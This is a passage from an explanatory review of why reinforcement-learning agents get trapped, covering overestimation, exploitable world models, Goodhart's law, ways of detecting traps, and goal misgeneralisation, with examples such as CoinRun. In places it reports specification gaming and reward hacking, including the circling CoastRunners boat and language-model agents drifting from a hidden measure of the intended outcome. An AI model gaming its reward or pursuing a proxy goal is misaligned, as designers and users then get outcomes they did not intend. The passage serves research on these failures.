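Agents that choose actions by estimated value have a different weakness, which is a tendency to overestimate the action they choose. Suppose four actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the highest, which is +1 unless all four errors are negative, so the estimate for its chosen action averages 0.875. In a longer task, the agent uses this inflated estimate to estimate the value of the previous state, and the error can spread.

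TD3, one of the two learning methods that Freitag and colleagues used, has safeguards against this. It trains two value estimates and uses the lower one. In the example, if the agent picks an action using the first estimate and the second is independent, taking the lower of the two reduces the average estimate from 0.875 to −0.06. In practice, the two estimates share much of their training data, so their errors are less independent.

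An agent that keeps learning has some protection against overrating a place, because it can lower its estimate after going there and getting less reward than it predicted. This protection ends when training stops, and it is weaker even during training for an agent that plans with a *world model*, a learned prediction of how the environment responds to each action. Suppose the world model for the nine-cell maze wrongly contains a gap in the wall between the fork and the goal. The agent predicts a return of 1 from walking through the gap and 0.81 from taking the short corridor. It walks into the wall, stays where it is, then plans again and makes the same move. Its reward is correct, but its policy is optimal for the maze in its world model, not for the real maze.

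*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes this failure in the same terms as reward hacking. Two models of an environment are *exploitable* if one policy is better than another under the first model but worse under the second. Here the corridor is better than the wall in the true maze but worse in the learned model. Reward hacking is the same kind of reversal between two rewards in one environment. Because both are *value inversions*, the proof that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable once an agent can vary its action probabilities freely also shows that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable.

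The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. If two such functions rank policies the same way throughout a small region, they do so everywhere. The proof cannot rely on linearity, because one wrong transition changes everything that happens afterwards.

Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking in the true environment, using a proxy that rewards each action in each state according to how much more often the wrongly preferred policy takes it than the other policy does. The wrongly preferred policy then scores higher on the proxy. Reward hacking cannot always be rewritten as model exploitation. When a reward depends only on the action, mistakes about where actions lead cannot change the policies' ranking. Model exploitation is also harder to rule out, because the mild conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable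 proxy for a finite set of policies do not guarantee a useful unexploitable model.

If small conflicts don't matter, there is a limit within which planning is safe. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any action in any state. The model and the true environment cannot contradict each other about two policies by more than 1 on both sides, the most that a single step can earn, as long as

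1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 1/√δ.

This allows δ to be as high as 1.2 per cent at γ = 0.9, but only about 0.01 per cent at γ = 0.99. The bound is tight for the worst case, and a typical model with the same error may do much less damage. The false gap in the maze is an error of 100 per cent for one action in one cell, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

### Does Goodhart's law cover these cases?

A value estimate, a distance and a world model all stand in for something the agent cannot measure directly. The agent optimises them and ends up where they are wrong, which sounds like Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also reads the law broadly, counting overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training data, as an instance.

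Some of the traps fit Manheim and Garrabrant's classification well. An agent that picks the highest of several noisy value estimates shows the regressional form, because it selects partly for noise. A planner that heads for a part of the maze where its model had little data shows the extremal form. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between them to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

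The size of rare errors matters too, and a false gap in a wall is a large one. Errors that follow a bell curve do little harm, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that when very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Distance to the goal is harder to classify under Goodhart's law. An agent that always steps closer to the goal follows this proxy into a region where the proxy stops working, so the failure is extremal. One could also call it causal, because reducing the straight-line distance does not shorten the route around a wall. It is not adversarial, because an agent pushing against a wall is not deliberately manipulating anything.

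One argument against calling these cases Goodhart failures is that, in every example, the policy that would have earned the most reward was also the best one for the goal. Better training would therefore lead these agents to the goal, whereas it would make the CoastRunners boat circle more reliably. Goodhart's law would also lose most of its content if it covered every mistake a learner makes, since every learner relies on estimates.

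This objection seems right for the first and third kinds of trouble, an unseen reward and a premature habit. An agent that has never received a reward has not optimised anything too hard. In the three-action example with exact gradients, the average reward climbs from 0.892 towards 1 without falling, so there is no Goodhart effect in the narrow sense of Karwowski and colleagues. A policy that settles on a wrong action has too little information about the others, and the error does not come from a proxy.

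For value estimates and world models, the objection conflates better fitting with better optimisation. Better fitting removes the trap by correcting the estimate, but better optimisation against an estimate that stays wrong can make the outcome worse, because a more thorough planner is more likely to find the false gap. Goodhart failures behave this way too, even though the proxy here is inside the agent and the designer never wrote it down.

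The same test gives mixed results for distance. A perfect optimiser of the reward that Trott and colleagues used would go round the wall, so for that reward the trap is a failure of search. But an agent that simply takes whichever step reduces the distance will stay in the dead end more reliably the more strictly it follows that rule. Goodhart's law explains very little on the pixel grid, where each correct switch reduces the distance and the agent gave up switching because it was still bad at it.

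More fundamentally, a trained policy may not be "optimising" its reward at all. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever led up to it ("reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent"), and that a trained agent need not care about reward. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume that the agent explores enough to discover every large reward, and real agents don't. On this view, an agent may repeat an action worth 0.9 when another is worth 1 because past rewards strengthened the habit, and the agent need not be comparing the two.

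Turner's argument fits the policy-gradient traps closely, and Turner later added a note that the essay is about agents trained this way. It fits less well when an agent searches for actions with high predicted reward, as a planner with a world model does. Goodhart's law applies whenever training selects behaviour by a measure, as it did with the boat, whether or not the agent wants its reward.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent from the target states that the agent acts to bring about. Once training stops, the metric no longer shapes the agent, but the agent keeps acting to bring about its target states. When an agent trained with a distance-based reward is stuck behind a wall, the goal still scores highest on the success metric, but the policy steers the agent to the dead end.

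## How can traps in a trained policy be found and traced to their cause?

To repair an agent that gets trapped, its designer has to find the traps and work out what causes them. The success rate doesn't show where the agent ends up when it fails. If an agent reaches the goal from 44 per cent of its starting states, one large trap or a dozen small ones may account for the other 56 per cent.

### Following every state to its end

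The grid worlds that Dash studied are small enough for a computer to list every state. Dash's agents always take the move that leads to the cell with the highest learned value, so each state has a single successor. One can draw a trained policy as a *functional graph*, with a dot for each state and an arrow to its successor, and follow the arrows to find every trap and its basin. The agents learn to reach whichever cell the experimenter names as the goal, so each goal has its own graph.

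Take a corridor of eight cells with the goal at cell 8, where the agent moves left or right and stays put if it walks into the end wall:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Next cell | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Goal |
| Path ends in | Cycle | Cycle | Cycle | Cycle | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal |

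These values have a false peak at cell 3, whereas correct values would rise all the way to the goal. An agent in cell 3 sees 0.5 on its left and 0.4 on its right, so it steps back to cell 2, then returns to cell 3 because it has the higher value. Cells 1 to 4 lead into this cycle, and cells 5 to 7 lead to the goal.

Dash describes each graph with a few numbers:

- The *goal basin fraction* is the share of all cells, including the goal, from which the agent ends at the goal. In the corridor it is 4/8.
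- *Local goal support* is the share of the goal's neighbouring cells from which the next step enters the goal. Cell 8 has one neighbour, cell 7, which leads into it, so support is 1.
- The *largest competing basin* is the share of all cells that lead into the biggest trap, here 4/8.
- *Fragmentation* is 1 minus the sum of the squared basin shares. It equals the chance that two independently drawn cells lie in different basins, here 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.

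The success rate is 3 out of 7, excluding the goal as a starting point and assuming a time limit of at least three steps.

If local support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell, however long it runs. The agent moves one cell at a time, so it can only enter the goal from a neighbouring cell, and zero local support means that the policy doesn't move into the goal from any neighbour. Local support above zero doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal from every cell. The corridor has full local support, and the agent still fails from four of its seven starting cells.

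Measuring local support also takes little computation. On an 8-by-8 grid, checking it for all 64 possible goals takes 224 single moves, whereas testing every start with every goal takes 4,032 runs.

Improving a single estimate can enlarge a trap. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the true value of cell 4 is about 0.97. Suppose further training raises its estimate from 0.4 to 0.55. The agent now goes from cell 3 to cell 4, but from cell 4 it still goes back to cell 3. It also turns back at cell 5, because 0.55 is more than the 0.5 at cell 6. The cycle is now between cells 3 and 4, cell 5 also leads into it, and success falls to 2 out of 7. The agent's moves depend on how neighbouring estimates compare, so a partial correction can send it the wrong way.

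### What the graphs of trained agents look like

Dash trained 20 agents in each of five settings. Within a setting, the agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random events in training. In the main setting, an open 8-by-8 grid, the agent had 16 steps to reach the goal. The success rate averaged over all starts and goals was 0.44, but ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds.

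These differences were hardly visible in the training records. One agent succeeded in 53 per cent of its last 100 training runs and another in 49 per cent, but in the full test the first reached the goal in 67 per cent of cases and the second in only 26 per cent. A single agent's results could also vary sharply between nearby goals. One agent reached a certain goal from every start, but with the goal two steps away, it ended up in a large trap from most starts.

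Dash counts a goal as failed if the agent reaches it from fewer than a quarter of the starts, and predicts failure when local support is at most 0.5. In the main setting, 92.1 per cent of the predicted failures were real, and the rule identified 92.9 per cent of all failures. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.925. Predicting failure only when support is zero produced no false predictions of failure, as the proof requires, but identified only 17.1 per cent of failures.

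Local support predicted failure with an F1 score of at least 0.881 in every setting, but a high F1 score is easy to get when most goals fail. On a 12-by-12 grid, about 78 per cent of goals failed, so always predicting failure would have scored 0.88, compared with 0.92 for local support. Local support was more informative in the main setting, where about 52 per cent of goals failed and always predicting failure would have scored only 0.68.

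High local support was also a less reliable sign of success on the larger grid. At least 119 of the 401 goals with full local support on that grid had a success rate below 75 per cent, compared with at least 34 of 453 in the main setting. A larger grid has more cells far from the goal, so the agent has more places to go wrong before it gets near the goal.

Dash also sorted all 7,760 graphs by their overall structure:

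| Structure | Share of graphs | Average success | Average local support | Average largest competing basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal basin covers at least 75% of cells | 17.4% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| One trap captures at least half the cells, and more than the goal does | 54.1% | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Several basins, with no trap capturing half the cells | 24.5% | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Other cases | 4.0% | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

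The most common failure was thus a single large trap. One trap dominated 64.9 per cent of graphs in the larger grid and 50.8 per cent in the main setting, and the larger grid raised the overall figure because it supplied more than a third of the graphs. The learning rule also affected how often graphs were split among several basins. This happened in 9.4 per cent of graphs in the main setting, where agents updated each estimate from the next one, and in 42.3 per cent when they learned only from the total reward of finished runs.

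Each agent trained for only 500 runs, which can cover at most an eighth of the 4,032 combinations of start and goal on the small grid and 2.4 per cent of those on the large one. Dash did not test whether longer training removes the traps, so many of them may be temporary. The experiment does rule out rewards at the traps as a cause, since only the goal brought a reward. But a functional graph can't show why the learned values that guide the agent peak in the wrong place.

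### When nobody can list the states

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't be listed one by one. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) divides the range of possible states into cells and simulates short stretches of movement from each one. It then draws an arrow from each cell to every other cell the robot might reach from it.

Because a cell can have several arrows, a trap appears as a group of cells that the robot can move among but not leave. A *Morse graph* merges each group of mutually reachable cells into a single dot, which makes the dead ends easy to see.

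With ten divisions per dimension, the number of cells grows from 100 in two dimensions to 100 million in eight. *MORALS* (2023) therefore uses a neural network to compress the robot's state into a few numbers and builds the graph from those. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) does this from images alone, taking several frames at a time because a single image doesn't show speed. It applies the method to four simulated tasks, including getting a humanoid robot up from the ground.

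The results are less certain than those from a functional graph, because a cell can have more than one path out. In this method, a cell belongs to the basin of a trap or goal if any path from the cell leads there. A cell with one path to the goal and another to a trap therefore belongs to both basins, and the method doesn't determine where the robot will end up. The arrows also come from a learned model of the robot's movement, and an error in that model can produce a false trap or hide a real one. Aladin and colleagues describe the basins as a "formal guarantee" of the long-term outcome, which seems too strong given these limits.

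### Crowded places and lasting traps

Another approach is to start many runs from random points and record where they are after a fixed number of steps. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, look for peaks outside the goal, which are places where many runs end up. Their crowding score is the total number of runs at the significant peaks outside the goal, divided by the number at the highest peak inside it.

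A crowded place may simply lie on the way to the goal, as a doorway does. Nasir and Zenati therefore start new runs from each peak p and measure the share E(p) that reach the goal, which they call the *escape ratio*. With h(p) as the number of runs at the peak, the trap score is

Σ h(p) × (1 − E(p)) / h(goal).

Suppose the goal's peak has 100 runs and two other places have 60 and 40. The crowding score is then 1. If every new run from the place with 60 reaches the goal and none from the place with 40 does, the trap score is 0.4.

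Nasir and Zenati trained agents in three small grid worlds, one of them with a U-shaped wall that the agent has to go round:

| Training runs | U-shape, crowding score | U-shape, trap score | Simple wall, trap score | Scattered blocks, trap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 750 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1,200 | 1.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

After 750 runs in the U-shaped grid, the agent didn't reach the goal from any of the crowded places. After 1,200 runs, crowding was almost as high as after 150, but nearly all of it was on the way to the goal. The crowding score alone would not have shown this improvement.

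In all three grids, the trap score rose between 150 and 750 runs and then fell. This suggests that traps in half-trained agents can disappear with more training, the possibility Dash did not test. However, Nasir and Zenati give only one figure for each stage, with no spread across seeds, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

The scores are harder to interpret than a basin fraction because they compare peaks, the most runs that end in any single cell, rather than totals. If 100 runs end in the goal, spread evenly over four cells, the goal's peak is 25. A trap that holds 25 runs in one cell then has a score of 1, even though 80 per cent of the 125 runs succeeded. The trap score also depends on how long the new runs last, because a run that ends before it can escape is counted as not escaping.

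Nasir and Zenati find the borders between basins by measuring how quickly runs from neighbouring starts separate. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 4 is in cell 2 after four steps, while one that starts in cell 5 is at the goal, six cells away. Agents that start in cells 1 and 2 are still one cell apart. The separation between starts in cells 4 and 5 marks the edge of the trap's basin. Such a separation can also mark a place where a small disturbance determines whether the agent succeeds.

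Nasir and Zenati applied the method to a ready-made policy meant to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. Its crowding score and trap score were both 3.90, and they call the policy "demonstrably unsafe". But they varied only the lander's horizontal and vertical starting position. They set the other six numbers that describe its state, including its speed, its angle and whether its legs touch the ground, to zero, so each run began with the lander upright and motionless in mid-air. A policy might handle such starts badly and still land well from ordinary ones.

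A map of positions can also mislead because landers may cross the same spot at different speeds without staying there. A new run that begins motionless at that spot starts in a different state from the landers that made it crowded. Nasir and Zenati don't report how often the policy lands from the game's usual starts, so the score is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show how serious the problem is.

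### Cycles that help

A policy can repeat a movement without being trapped. In the mountain-car task, which Nasir and Zenati also analyse, an underpowered car has to drive back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. It passes the same places at different speeds, so its full state doesn't repeat. The policy they tested had a trap score of zero.

Some useful cycles do repeat the full state, including the agent's memory. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with memory to solve mazes and play simple video games. Each agent attempted the same maze many times and kept its memory between attempts. Once it had found a good route, its network activity settled into a stable cycle. When the researchers disturbed either the network or the agent's situation in the maze, the agent soon returned to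 the cycle.

This cycle isn't a trap, because the agent reaches the goal and the environment then puts it back at the start. A program that flagged every stable cycle would wrongly flag this one. Li and colleagues studied only tasks that restart this way, which encourages repetition, and they note that agents in continuing tasks may behave differently.

### Searching for loops that tests miss

Test runs can miss a trap that the agent rarely enters. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses a *verifier* to look for such traps. A verifier is a program that searches all permitted inputs to a neural network for one that produces a given behaviour. Unless it runs out of time, it either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

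In one study, researchers trained policies for a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles, and kept 780 that had succeeded in at least 96 per cent of training runs. At each step, the robot can move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right on the spot. If it turns left and then right, its sensors give the same readings as before. Because the policies have no memory, the robot then repeats the two turns forever.

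To describe two steps in a row, the researchers had to specify for the verifier how a turn changes the sensor readings. They made this easy by placing the robot's seven distance sensors 30 degrees apart, so that each turn shifts the readings by one sensor and only one reading is new.

| Training method | Policies with a left-right loop, out of 260 |
|---|---|
| DDQN, which learns values | 260 |
| Reinforce, a simple policy-gradient method | 145 |
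| Proximal policy optimisation | 214 |

Seventy-nine per cent of these apparently successful policies had at least one such loop. A policy counted if even one set of sensor readings led to a loop, so the figure doesn't measure how often a robot would get stuck. Amir and colleagues also confirmed their results on a physical robot. The loops could depend on small details. In one simulated case, an extra obstacle to the robot's left changed the readings enough for it to leave the loop and reach the target.

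Some policies developed traps as training continued. The researchers saved each policy at five stages of training and checked whether the robot could get stuck turning in full circles. Among 52 families of DDQN policies, they counted 21 cases in which an earlier version had no such loop but a later one did. There were 10 such cases with Reinforce and one with proximal policy optimisation.

Verification takes longer as the loop gets longer. The verifier usually settled the two-step questions within minutes, but the twelve-step questions about full circles took hours, and 9.6 per cent of all questions exceeded the 12-hour limit, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units each. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) find that, across the field, tools for checking single decisions are mature but checks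 over many steps scale poorly. Amir and colleagues searched only for loops in which the robot stays on the spot, so a policy that passed could still send the robot repeatedly around a room.

### From the trap to its cause

After finding a trap, one still needs to know whether to change the reward, the training or the range of training conditions. Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give a test for a similar problem. A learning algorithm has produced a controller for a model helicopter by minimising a cost function in a simulator, but the controller flies the helicopter much worse than a human pilot does. If the controller flies well in the simulator, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, one compares the controller's cost with the pilot's. If the pilot's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimise the cost function. If it isn't, the cost function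 is wrong, because it doesn't favour the better flying.

This test needs only one policy that reaches the goal, which may come from a person, a hand-written program or another trained agent. Traps in large environments are difficult to diagnose mainly because it is hard to know the best possible policy, and this test doesn't require that knowledge.

**Comparing returns under the specified reward** can show whether a trap comes from the reward or from a failure to learn. The two returns to compare are those from staying in the trap and from going to the goal, starting in the same state. In the nine-cell maze with γ at 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 for entering cell A makes the return from shuttling about twice the return from finishing, so the trap comes from the reward. With a bonus of 0.1, finishing has the higher return, so an agent that keeps shuttling has failed to learn the better policy.

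The same reasoning shows that the reward did not cause the trap in the robot experiment. Amir and colleagues rewarded progress towards the target, added 1 for arriving and subtracted 0.001 at every step. A robot that turns on the spot receives only penalties, so any reasonably direct route to the target earns more.

A short test can misidentify the cause of a trap because a loop's value builds up over time. In the earlier example, a loop gives a reward of 1 every 4 steps, the goal gives 20 after 10 steps, and γ is 0.99. Over 40 steps, the loop is worth 8.4 and the goal 18.1, which suggests a learning failure. Without a time limit, the loop is worth 25.4, so the problem is the reward. The comparison should therefore cover the same time horizon as the returns the agent learned to maximise.

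The goal-reaching policy also has to be reasonably good. If it earns more than the trap, the trapped agent has missed a better policy, though an undiscovered trap may earn even more. If it earns less, the reward may be wrong, or the policy may just be slow. OpenAI's statement that no normal run of the CoastRunners course could match the circling boat's score is therefore stronger evidence that the reward was wrong than its comparison with human players.

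The trapped agent's own estimates are not a fair substitute for this comparison. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an agent that chooses between two actions, S and E. The agent's network must represent three features of its situation with two numbers, so some features must overlap. An agent that always chooses S can let features 1 and 2 overlap without harm, because it never needs both at once. After E it needs both, and confusing them causes errors.

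In an example from Shi and colleagues, S is worth 0 and E is worth 0.5 before any errors. When the network is fitted to S, errors reduce the return from E to −0.5, so S looks better when the agent tries E. If the agent switched to E and refitted the network, it would earn 0.5. In this model, an agent that initially chooses E less than about 38 per cent of the time ends up always choosing S, and one that starts above about 62 per cent ends up always choosing E. Shi and colleagues also found that neural-network agents with different starting preferences tended to settle on different policies.

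A trapped agent is stuck with its policy, though not necessarily in one place, and this can affect a test for traps. If the tester makes the agent try the route to the goal, its network may handle the unfamiliar route badly, and the route's return will look too low. A separately trained policy gives a fairer comparison.

**Retraining the agent** can show whether the fault lies in the learning or in the reward. New runs should use other seeds and different starting preferences, because further training from the same point may only strengthen the existing behaviour. If some of the new agents reach the goal and earn a higher specified return, the original agent had a learning failure. Dash's wide spread across seeds is what one would expect from such a failure. If the agents that reach the goal earn less than the trapped ones, the trapped agents have optimised the reward better, and the reward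 needs to change.

When every seed leads to the same trap, the reward may favour the trap, or all the agents may have explored in the same inadequate way, as those with a distance reward did in Trott and colleagues' point maze. Changing how the agents explore, or starting some runs beyond the obstacle, helps to separate the two explanations. If agents then find the goal and get a higher return there than in the trap, the problem was exploration.

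**Comparing training with new conditions** can help trace a trap to its cause. A trap that appears only after something changes suggests a failure to generalise. But as the robot policies show, a high average success rate in training isn't enough to establish that the trap is new, because it may already have existed in states the agent seldom visited.

If every training run in the corridor had started in cells 5 to 7, the agent would have had a perfect record. We would have found the trap only by starting the agent in cell 4, although the walls, goal and reward would be unchanged. To tell a failure to generalise from a failure to learn, we therefore need a record of the states the agent visited in training. If it often passed through the trap's basin and never learned the way out, learning failed. If it had never been there, its behaviour in those cells was extrapolated from what it had learned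 elsewhere.

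## Why can an agent that reached the goal in training miss it elsewhere?

Suppose every training run in the eight-cell corridor has the goal at cell 8. "Go to the goal" and "go right" then lead to the same moves and the same reward, so the agent may learn either one. If the designer later moves the goal to cell 4, an agent that has learned to go right still reaches it from cells 1 to 3. From any cell beyond the goal, it walks to cell 8 and pushes against the end wall forever.

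This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and more training of the same kind doesn't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere.

### Skill without the right goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their slides illustrate a capability failure with a game-playing agent that sees the screen with altered contrast.

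The difference matters because fixing one problem can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the environment model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward estimate is biased, the agent also reaches the wrong place more efficiently.

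A misgeneralising agent does badly on the reward it was trained on, unlike the CoastRunners boat, an example of specification gaming, which scored highly by circling. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two problems can occur together when a designer specifies a flawed goal and the agent then generalises badly from it.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over, since otherwise it memorises sequences of moves and fails when something changes. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends largely on which goal its network and training method can learn more easily. Proxies often have an advantage because they are simpler or give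 more frequent feedback.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Taking the coin ended the run and gave a reward of 10, the only reward available. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

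Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude program that switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent can therefore reach the goal in most runs without pursuing it.

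When the agent misses the coin, it can stay trapped. In one run shown by Armstrong and colleagues, it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. DeepMind's video page on goal misgeneralisation describes similar runs, which time out with no reward. The agent never encountered this situation in training, because each run ended as soon as it reached the coin by the wall. The network that Langosco and colleagues used also has no memory, so the agent can't detect that it has been at the wall for hundreds of steps.

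The agent might have learned to "move right" or "go to the wall" instead, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to find out which. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and every time it went through and kept moving right. This means the policy gets stuck at an ordinary wall only because it can't get past. The researchers also examined the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates value and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them, so the policy and critic had learned different wrong goals.

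The agent went for the coin much more reliably when the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels. Increasing that percentage helped further.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran three more tests in mazes, and the agent's failure is not a trap in all of them:

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent does | Lasting trap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Runs to the end | Yes, at the wall, if it misses the coin |
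| Cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the corner | Probably, in the empty corner |
| Line and gem | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Usually goes to the gem | Not shown |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chest | Occasionally; usually just a delay |

In the cheese task, the researchers also let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The larger the region, the better the agent did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

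The agent can't rely on position in the test with the line and the gem, so it has to choose between colour and shape. It went to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer meant, since "go to yellow things" fits the training as well as "go to lines". The agent also occasionally got stuck in a corner, which is a capability failure.

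In the keys-and-chests game, an agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. When chests are plentiful, the agent does well by looking for keys and opening any chests it comes across. If it behaves the same way when keys are plentiful, it goes after keys it will never need, which delays the remaining reward. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spends the rest of the run trying to collect those, leaving chests unopened.

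### Following the wrong partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem more broadly, as a learned program that competently pursues an undesired goal that served it well in training. In one example, the agent has no particular place to get stuck. It has to visit a set of spheres in the right order, and in training it is paired with an expert program that visits them in that order. The agent learns to follow its partner. When it is paired with a program that visits the spheres in the worst possible order, it keeps following and does far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent observes its rewards, so it has the information needed to detect the mistake.

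In another task, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield. An agent trained in runs of 25 steps gets too little experience without monsters, so in longer runs it keeps collecting shields after all the monsters have gone. An agent trained in runs of 100 steps switches almost entirely to apples.

Shah and colleagues also found a case in Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. They gave it example dialogues, each with two unknown letters, in which it asked for the letters' values and then worked out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well. The unnecessary question delayed the answer but didn't prevent it, as with most of the surplus keys.

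It is unclear how often current language models misgeneralise in this way. In the online discussion *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one participant recalls testing a model that mostly "does weird stuff" instead of competently pursuing a wrong goal, but expects this to change as systems become more capable. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language-model agents of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in simple grid worlds. Training widened the gap between the reward the agents could see and a hidden measure of the intended outcome, which is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralisation.

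### What decides which goal the agent learns?

Early demonstrations showed that agents can learn the wrong goal but gave little basis for predicting which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents learn in mazes of 8 by 8 cells. Each agent learned to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained on a different object. Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

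Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents favoured crosses most. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more than shape in the maze with the gem, so a designer can't rely on a rule such as "agents follow colour". Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature less than it would have without the earlier training.

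Brown and Young explain these effects with a small mathematical model. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training on an object raises both equally until the sum reaches a target. With a target of 4, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
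| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so the second stage adds only 2 more, split between colour and shape. This leaves black at 1 instead of 2. If the agent were offered a red ring and a black ring, it would pick the red one about 73 per cent of the time, although its latest goal was black.

In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the choice of objects matters more than their order. All the agents had the same kind of network and training method, with one random seed each, so the preference for shape may not hold for other networks.

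### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Adding training situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy may not solve the problem, because a designer may not know which situations those are, and a few of them may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows the second problem with a simple bound. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this agent, which then fails in environments where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

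One proposed alternative is a training objective based on *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary, in practice another program, looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. A maze with the cheese away from the corner can give the corner-seeking agent a regret close to 1, however rare such mazes are, so the adversary keeps choosing them until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

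This objective is called *minimax regret* because the agent minimises its maximum regret. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret in every level. If its maximum regret is at most 0.01, its return is within 0.01 of the best possible in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels. This guarantee covers every change in conditions that the adversary could have produced.

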